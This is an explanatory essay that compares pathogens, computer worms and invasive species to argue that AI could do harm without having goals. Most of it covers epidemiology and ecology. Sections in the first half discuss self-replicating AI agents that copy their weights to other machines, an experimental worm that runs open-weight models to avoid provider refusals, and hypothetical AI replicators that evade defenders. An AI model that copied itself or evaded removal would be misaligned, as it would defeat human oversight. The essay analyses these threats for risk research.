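# Pathogens, computer worms and invasive species as models of AI harm without a mind

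## What is a self-propagating harm, and in what sense is it agentless?

A self-propagating harm is damage caused by something that multiplies. Each infection or infestation leads to more, and the damage grows with their number. Infectious disease is the oldest example and by far the worst. *What are pathogens, and what have they done to and for us?* (Balloux and van Dorp, 2017) estimates that it has killed well over half of all the humans who have ever lived. Viruses and bacteria caused these deaths without intending them. Plants and animals that people carried to places where they did not evolve have also done damage by multiplying for centuries, and computer worms have done so since the 1980s. These cases bear on a dispute about whether AI would need a mind or goals to be dangerous.

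In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Häggström quotes a 2014 essay in which the philosopher John Searle argued that it does. Searle granted that a nonconscious computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess, but he held that a malicious superintelligence would need real malice, which is impossible without consciousness. Häggström replied that a chess program that tunes itself by self-play may come to favour putting both rooks on a particular file, though no programmer told it to, and that whether this preference is real makes no difference to how well it plays. His reply seems right about consciousness, but his example still involves a goal, or at least something that works like one.

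Recent papers differ on the role of goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) divides agency into three properties, including goal-directedness, that a system can have to varying degrees. It claims that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers the paper describes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that catastrophe does not require consciousness, hostility or an explicit intention to harm, and includes organisational failure and competitive deployment among the routes to it.

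Part of the disagreement is about words. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant objected to the phrase "pursuing its own goals", arguing that harm comes from human values imprinted into the model. Another would apply the phrase to any harmful action that humans didn't intend. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, worries that people who know machine learning but not the biology or psychology of goals will project their own evolved wants onto software. Some terms therefore need defining first.

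### The things that spread

Balloux and van Dorp define a pathogen as an organism, such as the plague bacterium, that causes disease in its host. Pathogens are rare. Biologists have described about 1,400 that infect humans, out of perhaps a trillion microbial species. Pirofski and Casadevall (2012), in *What is a pathogen?*, prefer "a microbe that can cause damage in a host". They point out that defining a pathogen by the microbe alone is difficult, because laboratory culture can weaken a dangerous microbe and passage through a host can make it dangerous again.

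The standard definitions of computer worms and viruses come from Eugene Spafford of Purdue University, who analysed the Morris worm of November 1988. In *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991), Spafford defines a worm as a program that runs independently and can propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is a piece of code that adds itself to other programs and runs only when they run. Elk Cloner, which circulated on Apple II computers in 1981, is an early example. Newspapers use "virus" for both, and some programs are hard to classify. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), Spafford put ILOVEYOU, the mass infection of May 2000, closer to a Trojan horse (a harmful program that a user starts by mistake) because somebody had to open it.

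An invasive species is one that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, outside its native range, where it establishes itself, spreads and does harm. A familiar example is the cane toad, which sugar-industry scientists released in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles. Most introduced species do not become invasive. Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023), in *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, count more than 37,000 species that have established themselves in new regions with human help, and find evidence of negative impacts for more than 3,500.

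Pathogens, computer worms and invasive species are all replicators, meaning things that get copied and whose own features affect how many copies are made. A chain letter is also a replicator, because threatening bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain probably gets it copied more often. Butterick's *Domination* uses a tornado, which feels nothing about the houses it flattens, to picture an AI catastrophe that would be "consequential but not agentic". A tornado is not a replicator, though, because it does not produce more tornadoes, and its damage stops when the wind does. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) makes the same distinction between a bomb, which blows up only once, and a self-copying robot, which can become many.

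### The reproduction number

Whether a replicator spreads widely depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new infections that one infection causes. If an outbreak begins with 100 infections and R stays constant, generation n contains 100 × Rⁿ infections.

| Generation | New infections, R = 2 | New infections, R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 200 | 80 |
| 2 | 400 | 64 |
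| 5 | 3,200 | 33 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 11 |
| Total, generations 0 to 10 | 204,700 | 457 |

If an outbreak starts with 100 infections and R is 0.8, the expected total approaches 100 ÷ (1 − 0.8), or 500. A defender who pushes R below the threshold of 1 does not need to find and stop every infection, because the chains die out by themselves.

R depends on both the replicator and its surroundings. Epidemiologists therefore distinguish the basic reproduction number, which assumes that everyone is susceptible, from the effective one, which describes the population as it is. If a disease has a basic number of 2, its effective number falls to about 1 once half the population is immune, assuming people mix evenly. Patching computers lowers a worm's effective number in the same way. Changes in the surroundings can also raise R. Roy and colleagues describe invasive species that stay at low density for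 a long time, then increase when a competitor disappears or a missing dispersal agent arrives. In effect, R has risen above 1, even though the species itself may not have changed.

R does not measure how fast a harm spreads. Ten generations take fifty days if each lasts five days, and fifty minutes if each lasts five minutes. R can also mislead if it is calculated for the wrong chain of transmission. Bubonic plague spreads through rodents and fleas and barely passes from person to person, so counting only transmission between humans would give an R near zero for what Balloux and van Dorp call possibly the biggest killer in human history.

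### Two senses of "agentless"

Agentless harm is harm whose immediate cause has no beliefs, aims or plans, whether or not a person made or released it. The harm a computer worm does is agentless in this sense, even though somebody wrote the worm. People also use the word for harm that no agent started, such as a natural pandemic.

| Case | Who started it | Aims in the thing that spreads |
|---|---|---|
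| A virus that jumps from animals to people | Nobody | None |
| The cane toad in Australia | People who wanted fewer beetles | Food and mates, but not conquest |
| The Morris worm | A graduate student | None |
| Stuxnet, a worm for sabotaging industrial equipment | Authors who wanted the damage | None |

Only the first case is agentless in both senses, and even there people contribute to the spread. Air travel, for instance, probably helped carry Zika to Brazil, though no passenger set out to carry it. The toad is an awkward fit for a different reason. An individual toad hunts and looks for mates, so it is odd to say that it has no aims, but none of its aims concern the harm. Toads colonise northern Australia because many of them feed and breed there, not because any toad is trying to colonise it.

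The two worms differ in what their makers wanted, but hardly at all in what spreads. Neither program could judge whether it had spread too far. Spafford argued that such programs should be named for how they propagate, because intent and effect are both hard to judge. Some of his colleagues refused to call the 1988 program a worm because they thought of worms as harmless, while others doubted that this one was destructive. A program's origin matters for assigning blame, but stopping an outbreak depends mostly on the thing that spreads.

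The table leaves out one possibility, a spreading thing with aims of its own that bear on the harm. The soldiers of the Spanish conquest of the Americas are a human example. They had plans, unlike the measles and smallpox that came with them and greatly aided the conquest.

Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, defines agency more broadly. He credits bacteria, slime moulds and insects with robust agency because they harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, so by his definition the bacteria that cause plague are agents. He thinks that self-reproducing digital systems with this kind of agency, and no great intelligence, are a nearer threat than superintelligence. Although he would call these systems agents, his concern still applies here, because they need no beliefs or plans to spread out of control.

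### Fixed, evolving and strategic replicators

"Agentless" lumps together things that behave very differently when someone tries to stop them. A scale with three positions helps.

A fixed replicator, such as the Morris worm or the 2017 worm WannaCry, copies itself by an unchanging method. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that traditional worms like these exploit predetermined vulnerabilities, and that patching those vulnerabilities can halt them. The defender has to understand the method only once, but the damage may still be severe if that takes a week and the worm spreads in an hour.

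When a replicator's copies vary and some variants leave more copies than others, the population adapts without any copy planning it. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that attempts to remove a replicator select for the copies best at evading removal, which is why drug-resistant bacteria exist and why, by his count, humans have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. The necessary changes can be small. Balloux and van Dorp report that a single amino-acid change was enough to turn a human-adapted *Staphylococcus* bacterium into a pathogen of rabbits. But evolution has no foresight, so a bacterium cannot hide now in anticipation of a future antibiotic.

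A strategic replicator would be one whose copies model the defender and choose actions based on the response they expect. No pathogen, toad or conventional worm does this. Strategy in this sense is a matter of competence, so it leaves open Searle's question about real desires. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly separates competence from intent. In its classification of a sudden loss of control to a single AI, the system must be able to make and execute plans, but its intent may vary.

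Malware that mutates its own code is a good test of the scale. Some programs re-encrypt or rearrange themselves each time they copy, following a rule the author wrote in advance, so that no two copies look alike to a scanner. Fred Cohen's definition of a computer virus from the 1980s already allowed for "a possibly evolved copy of itself". But these programs are usually not evolving replicators, because evolution also needs offspring to inherit the variation. If every copy scrambles itself afresh, one that slips past a scanner by luck has descendants no better at evading it than any others, and the thousandth generation is about as easy to catch as the first. The rule never changes, so the program is fixed, even if it is hard to recognise. In the science fiction stories by David Gerrold that Spafford retells, noise on a telephone line alters a program called VIRUS, and the commercial cure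 stops working. If the altered program then passes its alteration on to its copies, selection can act on it.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built for an experiment is harder to place on the scale. It uses an AI model to generate a separate attack strategy for each machine it reaches, so its behavior is not fixed. A single copy can adapt this way without selection. Yet tailoring an attack to a target falls short of predicting what a defender will do next. The worm therefore sits between fixed and strategic without having evolved, so a replicator does not have to pass through every stage of the scale in order.

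### What an AI system would have to copy

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. What it learns in training is stored in its weights, often many billions of numbers that developers save as ordinary files. By itself, a model only produces text. An AI agent is a model combined with software, called scaffolding, that gives the model a written goal, then repeatedly carries out the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, such scaffolding can make a model goal-directed even without further tuning. To copy itself, an agent of this kind would have to get both the weights and the software running on another machine with enough memory and processing power.

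An AI agent that copies itself along with its model has to move far more data than a classic worm. The starter program that the Morris worm sent ahead of itself was 99 lines long, whereas a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, fills 140 gigabytes. An agent could copy only its software and leave the model on a company's servers, but then the company can cut the copy off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, remove that dependence. Guan and colleagues ran such models on the machines their worm had taken over, and they note that a provider's refusals and rate limits are irrelevant to it. A self-replicating prompt moves no weights. It is text that makes one AI system pass the same text to the next, and it most closely resembles a chain letter.

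A model's weights are normally copied exactly, so if an AI agent spread by copying its own weights, its copies would inherit no differences unless something altered the weights or instructions along the way. Without such changes, their contents would be as fixed as the Morris worm's. The copies could still behave differently from one machine to the next, and a capable enough model might plan how to evade the people trying to remove it.

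## How do pathogens and invasive species cause catastrophe without aiming at it?

Pathogens and invasive species do damage as a by-product of living and multiplying, and the amount depends as much on the setting as on the organism. Myxoma virus gives the South American forest rabbit a harmless lump on the skin, but when it escaped in Australia in 1950, it killed nearly every European rabbit it infected.

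### How a pathogen gets from host to host

A pathogen has to enter a host, multiply there, get out again and reach another host before the infection ends. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, start from a standard formula for the reproduction number that covers these steps:

R = βS ÷ (μ + ν + γ)

The numerator is the rate at which one infected host causes new infections. S is the density of hosts that can still catch the disease, and β measures how readily it passes to them. The denominator is the rate at which infections end, because the host dies of something else (μ), dies of the infection (ν) or recovers (γ). In this formula, the host's death from either cause only cuts the infection short and never counts as a gain.

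Isolating patients lowers R less when a disease spreads before symptoms appear. People with SARS in 2003 mostly passed it on after they had fallen ill, so hospitals could stop it by isolating them. With COVID-19, people are often infectious for a day or two before they feel anything. If a disease has an R of 3 and 40% of its transmission happens before symptoms, perfectly isolating every patient as soon as symptoms begin would still leave R at 1.2, and the outbreak would keep growing.

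Immunity also lowers R, but it favours variants that evade it. Influenza viruses often make copying errors, some of which change the surface proteins that antibodies recognise. If immunity in half the population has cut the old strain's effective number from 2 to 1, a variant that those antibodies don't recognise still has an effective number of 2, even if it is no better at infecting people who were never immune. The variant arises by accident and spreads because so many people are immune to the old strain.

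*World health statistics 2026* (World Health Organization [WHO], 2026) estimates that there were 22.1 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2023, meaning deaths above the number that earlier trends predicted. Only 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths were reported in that period. Much of the gap comes from COVID-19 deaths that were not recorded as such, but some people died because health care had broken down. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths, 17.9% above the expected number of deaths. WHO attributes this to more lethal variants, such as Delta, and severe strain on health systems.

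### The trade-off between harming a host and spreading from it

Natural selection can favour pathogens that harm their hosts, as Visher, Evensen and colleagues (2021) explain in *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence*. A pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host is more likely to infect the next one on contact, but it also does more damage and may kill the host sooner. Selection favours the level of virulence, or harm to the host, that yields the most new infections. Until the 1980s most biologists expected parasites to evolve towards harmlessness, since a dead host passes nothing on, but the field gave up this view because of the trade-off between virulence and transmission.

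Suppose, for example, that recovery and deaths from other causes end 5% of infections each day, and that three strains differ in how fast they multiply.

| Strain | New infections per day | Daily death rate from infection | Average length of infection | R | Share of hosts killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.12 | 1% | 16.7 days | 2.0 | 17% |
| Medium | 0.30 | 5% | 10 days | 3.0 | 50% |
| Fast | 0.40 | 20% | 4 days | 1.6 | 80% |

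The medium strain spreads most, and it kills half the hosts it infects, so an intermediate level of harm can still be terrible. The fastest strain gains little transmission from its extra speed and loses six days of spreading. If transmission had kept rising in proportion to the death rate, the fastest strain would have spread most. The theory therefore predicts an intermediate level of harm only when faster growth brings diminishing gains in transmission.

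There is less direct evidence for the trade-off than its standing in textbooks suggests. Cressler and colleagues call demonstrations of it surprisingly uncommon and note that few experiments measure the quantities used in the models. One of the better tests, *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen*, studied a bacterium that inflames the eyes of house finches and found that isolates that caused more swelling spread faster to healthy birds. But *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of pathogens that can survive outside a host and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission.

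### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

The case that inspired the theory began as an attempt to control European rabbits in Australia, which had hundreds of millions of them by 1950, possibly many more. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015) report in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* that field releases of myxoma virus in the 1930s had failed, the first of them in very dry country with no mosquitoes to carry it. Between March and November 1950, researchers inoculated wild rabbits with the virus at five sites in the Murray Valley, but it spread poorly and seemed to die out.

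In December the virus reappeared, and over the summer it spread across south-eastern Australia. Floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country, rabbits were abundant, and landholders probably helped by moving infected animals around. R had evidently risen from below 1 to well above it, and the change in the weather is enough to explain the rise. The strain killed an estimated 99.8% of the rabbits it infected, and some local populations fell by 99% or more. Observers guessed that the first outbreak killed tens of millions of rabbits, but admitted they had little basis for the number.

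The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected virus samples from the field year after year and tested each one on five or six laboratory rabbits. These rabbits came from stock that had not evolved under exposure to the virus, so any change in the results had to come from the virus itself. Five rabbits are too few to distinguish a virus that kills 99% from one that kills 95%, so Fenner also graded the samples by how long the rabbits lived.

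| Grade | Infected rabbits that die | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | up to 13 days |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3A | 90–95% | 17–22 days |
| 3B | 70–90% | 23–28 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
| 5 | under 50% | not determined |

The released strain was grade 1. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that slightly weaker strains dominated within two years, even though people were still releasing the original. Grade 3 strains then remained the most common for about thirty years. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from infected skin, so a rabbit that lives for three weeks with open sores gives them more chances to spread it than one that dies in eleven days. A grade 5 infection spreads poorly because the rabbit's immune system soon clears the virus from the skin.

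In laboratory rabbits, grade 4 virus passed to mosquitoes most easily, but the more virulent grade 3 dominated in the wild, probably because wild rabbits were becoming resistant. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits that had never been exposed to the virus and infected them with a standard test strain. Over seven yearly outbreaks, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%. A grade 3 virus behaves like a weaker one in a resistant rabbit, so the virus had to be somewhat more virulent to stay in the skin long enough for mosquitoes to pick it up.

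Resistance rose in steps rather than steadily. Cooke, Taggart and Patel (2023) put 45 years of such tests on a single scale in *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. They found a fast rise in the first ten years, a plateau of ten to fifteen years, and a second rise after people introduced European rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus. A pure arms race, in which each side's improvement drives the other's, would not produce these steps. Cooke and colleagues argue that fleas, food supply and the number of young rabbits surviving to breed also mattered. Their explanation seems right for the rabbits, though it rests on 36 scattered trials, and they point out that nobody had measured resistance for almost thirty years.

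The virus, meanwhile, kept changing. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) compared virus samples from the 1950s and the 1990s in rabbits with no resistance. Most of the 1990s samples caused a lethal immune collapse resembling septic shock. In *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022) tested samples from 2012 to 2015 in laboratory rabbits. Some killed every rabbit, while others were much weaker. The researchers warn that because the disease has changed, modern virulence grades are not directly comparable with Fenner's.

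### Do replicators become mild?

Myxoma virus, often cited as evidence that a new disease will weaken by itself, went from killing nearly all infected rabbits to killing most of them, and some lineages later became more lethal again. In Britain, where the virus arrived in 1953, nearly 36% of the samples tested in 1981 were the highly lethal grade 2, and fewer than 2% were the milder grade 4. Part of the fall in rabbit deaths came from inherited resistance, which spread because less resistant rabbits died. Even so, Australian rabbit numbers in the early 1990s were perhaps 5% of their old level in farming country and 25% in the drier rangelands.

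The case does show that selection can reduce harm when the harm gets in the way of spreading. A rabbit that dies of myxomatosis dies while it is still infectious, so its death limits the spread of the virus. But most people who die of COVID-19 die weeks after infection, when they have already passed on nearly all the virus they were going to. Their deaths barely lower R, so there is little selection against killing them. Delta, the variant WHO links to the peak in deaths, arose after the virus had been spreading among people for many months.

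Visher and colleagues explain that early in an epidemic, when susceptible hosts are plentiful, strains that spread fast have the advantage, even if they use up their hosts quickly. Milder strains may gain the advantage only later, when new hosts are scarce and much of the damage may already be done.

The amphibian chytrid fungus is perhaps the clearest case of harm that selection does little to restrain. It grows in the skin that frogs, toads and salamanders need to take in water and salts, and it can stop their hearts. *Biodiversity is decimated by the cascading effects of the amphibian-killing chytrid fungus*, a 2019 global assessment by Ben Scheele and colleagues, links the fungus to declines in at least 500 amphibian species, 90 of them now extinct. These declines can be very quick. On the Caribbean island of Dominica, the mountain chicken, a large edible frog, lost over 85% of its population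 in fewer than 18 months, according to *Dynamics and genetics of a disease-driven species decline to near extinction*.

A parasite can wipe out one host species and survive if it has others, as the amphibian fungus does. Researchers had found it in 1,375 of the 2,525 amphibian species they had sampled, and some of these species carry it without much trouble. It can therefore keep spreading after a vulnerable frog species has disappeared, and that loss does almost nothing to favour a milder strain. By contrast, myxoma virus's original South American host was absent from Australia, so a strain that ran out of European rabbits there had no other host.

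The harm the fungus does also depends on the setting. Amphibians in Central America and Australia suffered badly, but *Dramatic Declines of Montane Frogs in a Central African Biodiversity Hotspot* noted in 2016 that amphibians across much of Africa and in Madagascar had tested positive with no large-scale declines reported. Some declines may have been missed because too few people were counting frogs, and that paper itself was about mountain frogs in Cameroon that had become hard to find. But the difference is probably partly real, since climate and local species' history with the fungus both affect how sick they get.

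### How an introduced species becomes a pest

An invasion has four steps. People transport a species, it establishes a self-sustaining population, it spreads, and it affects what was there before. A species can fail at any step. The rabbits that myxoma later killed, for example, took a long time to succeed. Settlers brought domestic breeds to Australia from 1788, but for decades these spread only locally. The 2015 review by Kerr and colleagues traces the invasion of the continent to a small group of wild rabbits that arrived from Britain in 1859.

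Ecologists attribute much of the difference between failed and successful invasions to propagule pressure, which is how many individuals arrive and how often. Small groups can die out by bad luck, even in places that suit them. In the simplest model, where births and deaths happen at constant average rates and each individual leaves R offspring on average, the chance that a group of n individuals eventually dies out is (1/R)ⁿ when R is above 1. With an R of 1.5, a single arrival fails 67% of the time, but a group of ten fails less than 2% of the time. The model ignores sex, so a lone animal that needs a mate is more likely to fail than it predicts. Separate arrivals also give some protection against a drought or fire that would kill a whole group at once. The number of arrivals is not the only factor, however. In Australia, one small shipment of wild rabbits spread more than domestic rabbits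 had in seventy years.

A newcomer may also leave its parasites and predators behind, an advantage that ecologists call enemy release. European rabbits reached Australia without the European rabbit flea, and they faced no disease like myxomatosis there until 1950, when people released the virus that causes it. This one enemy cut rabbit numbers by over 90%. The drop shows that an enemy can suppress an invader, but it is weaker evidence that escaping enemies made the rabbits invasive, because the virus came from South America and was not one of the enemies they had left behind. In other invasions the newcomer picks up local parasites or predators, and the advantage shrinks or disappears.

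Many invaders also go through a lag, staying scarce for years or decades before their numbers explode. Some lags appear even when the growth rate is constant. A population of ten that doubles every year needs ten years to pass 10,000, and people may notice it only at the end. Other lags end because something changes, such as the loss of a competitor, an example Roy and colleagues give, or the arrival of better-suited stock, as the wild rabbits of 1859 suggest. It is hard to tell a harmless species from one that is still in its lag.

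Cane toads were released in Australia in 1935 and failed to control the sugar industry's beetles. They harm native animals mainly through the poison in their skin, which is a defence. Australian predators such as quolls and monitor lizards had no previous exposure to it, and they die after biting the toads. The poison would protect the toads just as well if no quoll had ever lived in Australia.

*Constructing an Invasion Machine* reports that the cane toads' invasion front advanced by 1 to 15 kilometres a year in the first decades and now advances by 55 to 60. Radio-tracked toads in long-settled areas moved less than 10 metres a night on average, while those at the front moved more than 200. *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* found that toads in their native range and in Hawai'i also move little, so the toads at the front are the ones that have changed. Their offspring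 move like their parents even when raised in captivity, which suggests that the difference is inherited.

Part of the cause is spatial sorting. The toads that travel farthest reach new ground first, where they can mate only with other fast toads. Some of their young inherit the speed of both parents, and the fastest of these make up the next front. *Tumor Evolution in Space*, a paper on the spread of cancers, recounts how theorists have shown that this process can separate fast from slow animals without natural selection, so the fast toads need not leave more young than the slow ones. *It is lonely at the front* found that relative leg length first fell as the toads crossed Australia and then rose again at the front, so the bodily changes behind their speed are more complicated than the popular story of toads growing longer legs.

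Most introductions do far less harm. In the 1990s the biologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed the "tens rule", which holds that roughly one imported species in ten appears in the wild, one in ten of those establishes itself, and one in ten of the established species becomes a pest. Taken literally, that is one pest per thousand imported species. Roy and colleagues counted more than 3,500 harmful species among more than 37,000 established ones, or about 9.5%, which fits the last step well. Critics object that the earlier steps are hard to measure, because most failed introductions go unrecorded, and that the rate varies widely between groups. Mammals and birds that people release on purpose have established themselves far more often than one time in ten. The estimate for the last step may also be too low, because many species counted as harmless have not been studied, and some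 may still be in their lag phase.

The harmful minority still does great damage. The Intergovernmental Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), for which Roy and colleagues wrote, found that invasive species had played a key role in 60% of global plant and animal extinctions (*Media Release*, 2023). Their documented cost passed $423 billion in 2019 and has quadrupled every decade since 1970. IPBES's *The role of businesses in the management and governance of biological invasions* calls the 2019 figure a likely gross underestimate. The growth rate calls for more caution, because documented costs can also rise when more people study the damage.

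## Why do mindless replicators look as if they had purposes?

Influenza's surface proteins change by accident, and some of the changes help the virus escape antibodies. People naturally say that the virus changes them in order to escape, because natural selection preserves the traits that a purposeful designer might have picked.

A small inherited difference in how many copies a replicator makes can change a whole population. Suppose one virus in a million carries a mutation that gives it 10% more descendants per generation than the others. After about 145 generations, its descendants make up half the population. Variants that spread badly disappear, so an observer who arrives late sees mostly the ones that spread well.

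The theologian William Paley argued that well-designed organisms imply a designer, as a watch implies a watchmaker. *Teleonomy* recounts how Darwin showed that selection could make organisms look designed without a designer. Yet *Natural selection according to Darwin* points out that the first edition of the *Origin* habitually describes natural selection as if it were an intelligent agent, "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* reports that Alfred Russel Wallace, who had reached the theory independently, complained to Darwin that the word "selection" encouraged readers to imagine a forward-looking designer.

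### What "selfish" means in "the selfish gene"

Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) shifted the apparent purpose from the organism to the gene. Dawkins explicitly defined selfishness by effects rather than motives. A thing behaves selfishly if it raises its own chances of survival and lowers another's. A gene survives through copies in later generations, so a selfish gene is one whose effects make it more common than rival versions of the same gene. The animal that carries it need not be selfish. A gene that leads a bee to die defending its hive can spread if the bee's relatives, who are likely to carry copies, survive as a result.

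Robert Wilson's review of Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) discusses an example from the red fire ant. Workers with one version of a gene called *Gp-9* behead queens that lack it, probably recognising them by smell, and so remove carriers of the rival version. Saying that the gene "wants" its competitor dead means only that a stretch of DNA affects behaviour in a way that leads to more copies of that DNA.

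An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as leg length. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins argued that the phenotype extends beyond the body. A beaver's dam is part of the phenotype of beaver genes, because genes that lead to better dams leave more copies. By the same reasoning, an infected animal's behaviour can be part of its parasite's phenotype. *Mechanisms of Host Behavioral Change in Toxoplasma gondii Rodent Association* (Vyas, 2015) describes the hypothesis that parasites can change a host's behaviour in ways that benefit the parasite and not the host.

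### Reasons that nobody has

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended talk of purposes in such cases. We can predict a chess computer's next move from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules is much quicker. Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. He rejected any sharp line between genuine and "as if" talk of beliefs in Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a set of reviews of a book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, with Godfrey-Smith's replies.

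Dennett also held that there can be reasons that nobody has. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes its host's eggs out of the nest. It has a good reason to, because the foster parents then bring it all their food, but neither the chick nor its ancestors knew this. Dennett called such a reason a free-floating rationale. Rouse, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, describes this as the view that organisms have reasons for their behaviour even though they cannot represent those reasons to themselves or to others. The biologist Julian Huxley took nearly the opposite view in 1942, writing that the purposiveness of organisms was "apparent only".

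Huxley and Dennett would have expected the same behaviour from a cuckoo chick, so choosing between their views may seem to make no practical difference. A rationale is useful to a biologist mainly when it suggests a test that could prove it wrong.

### A fungus that changes where ants die

The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* reproduces by infecting and killing an ant, growing a stalk out of the back of its head and releasing spores. Hughes, Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection*, followed infected ants in a Thai rainforest. Healthy ants of this species nest about 20 metres up and rarely come down, except along trails between trees. The infected ones wandered alone near the ground and had convulsions that often made them fall. They eventually bit into the veins of leaves and died there. The 16 bites the team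 timed clustered around noon. Earlier work at the site had found that the ants die about 25 centimetres above the soil, where conditions suit the fungus.

Neither the fungus nor the ant has to measure height for the ant to end up on a low leaf, even though the fungus seems to have chosen it. An ant that keeps falling cannot get back to the canopy, and if it climbs the nearest small plant after each fall, it will end up biting something close to the ground. Its jaw muscles waste away, so its jaws stay locked after death. Researchers found fungal cells packed between the muscle fibres and around the brain, but none inside the brain.

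Researchers have begun to work out the chemistry. Beckerson, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *The First of Us*, studied a small protein that a related fungus secretes. They injected it into healthy ants, which then spent more time near a repellent smell, touched other ants less with their antennae and clustered less with nestmates. Dulling an ant's sense of smell could help detach it from the colony, which would explain part of the behaviour but not the climbing or the locked jaws.

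Asking what infected ants gain the fungus by dying outside the nest pointed to a good experiment, even though the obvious answer was incomplete. That answer is that ants quickly clear away their dead, before the fungus has time to grow its stalk. *Long-Term Disease Dynamics for a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies* reports a test with another species of the fungus. The researchers put 14 infected corpses in a nest with live ants and 14 in nest material without any. None of the 28 reached the stage that produces spores. The live ants removed nine corpses, as the obvious answer predicts, but the fungus also failed in the corpses they left and in all 14 kept without ants, so something about the nest itself seems to stop it.

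### Do infected rodents lose their fear of cats, or of everything?

*Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, reproduces sexually only in the intestines of cats and their relatives. It also forms cysts in the brains and muscles of rodents, and cats become infected by eating those rodents. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011) report in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii* that infected rats approach the smell of cats, which healthy rats avoid, but respond normally to the smells of other predators and score normally on anxiety tests. The change is so specific that it looks designed to get the parasite into a cat.

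Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues found a much broader change in mice (*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, 2020). They let mice choose between compartments that smelled of bobcat, fox, guinea pig or the mouse itself. Infected mice explored the fox and guinea pig smells more than healthy mice did and showed no special attraction to bobcat. They were also more willing to spend time near an anaesthetised rat, another predator of mice. Mice with more cysts generally showed larger changes, and the researchers attribute the loss of fear to brain inflammation.

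In *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*, Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) went back to rats because, they argued, the infection makes mice too ill for a fair test. They infected the rats with parasites engineered to make different amounts of an enzyme involved in producing dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The more of the enzyme the engineered parasites made, the longer the rats stayed in an area that smelled of cat. But rats infected with ordinary parasites stayed longest of all, perhaps because the engineering had weakened the other strains. The groups were small, with 11 to 15 rats for each engineered strain. The study measured behaviour in the cat-scented area, so it is better evidence about the mechanism than about how the rats would react to another predator, such as a fox.

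Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *High prevalence rates of Toxoplasma gondii in cat-hunted small mammals* reports that in Switzerland 7 of 63 water voles killed by cats carried the parasite, compared with none of 48 caught in traps. If infection made no difference to how voles were caught, the chance that all seven infected voles would be among those killed by cats is less than 2%. But the numbers would be the same if the infected voles had become careless about everything or were simply weak.

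*Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* noted in 2021 that researchers held a wide range of views on how specific the effects are, and the newer rat experiment has not settled the matter. A general loss of fear might still help the parasite, and selection might have favoured it, so the mouse results do not rule out manipulation. A specific loss of fear of cats and a general loss of fear would both explain why a cat catches an infected mouse, but they predict different behaviour when the mouse meets a fox. Talk of purposes can hide this kind of difference.

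### When is it reasonable to call something an agent?

According to Wilson's review, Okasha defends treating organisms as agents, as when biologists say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself, but thinks that treating natural selection as an agent often leads to confusion. For Okasha, an organism counts as an agent if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, its fitness.

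Some flowering plants fall short of this because genes in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy, make them male-sterile. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds and not pollen, so those genes lose nothing when a plant makes no pollen, and they gain if it makes more seeds instead. Okasha allows that one can call male sterility a goal of the mitochondrial genes, though it isn't a goal of the plant. He grants that genes are agents in a weaker sense than organisms are, because they show no goal-directed behaviour and do not respond flexibly to their surroundings. The case for treating them as agents rests entirely on their having adaptations.

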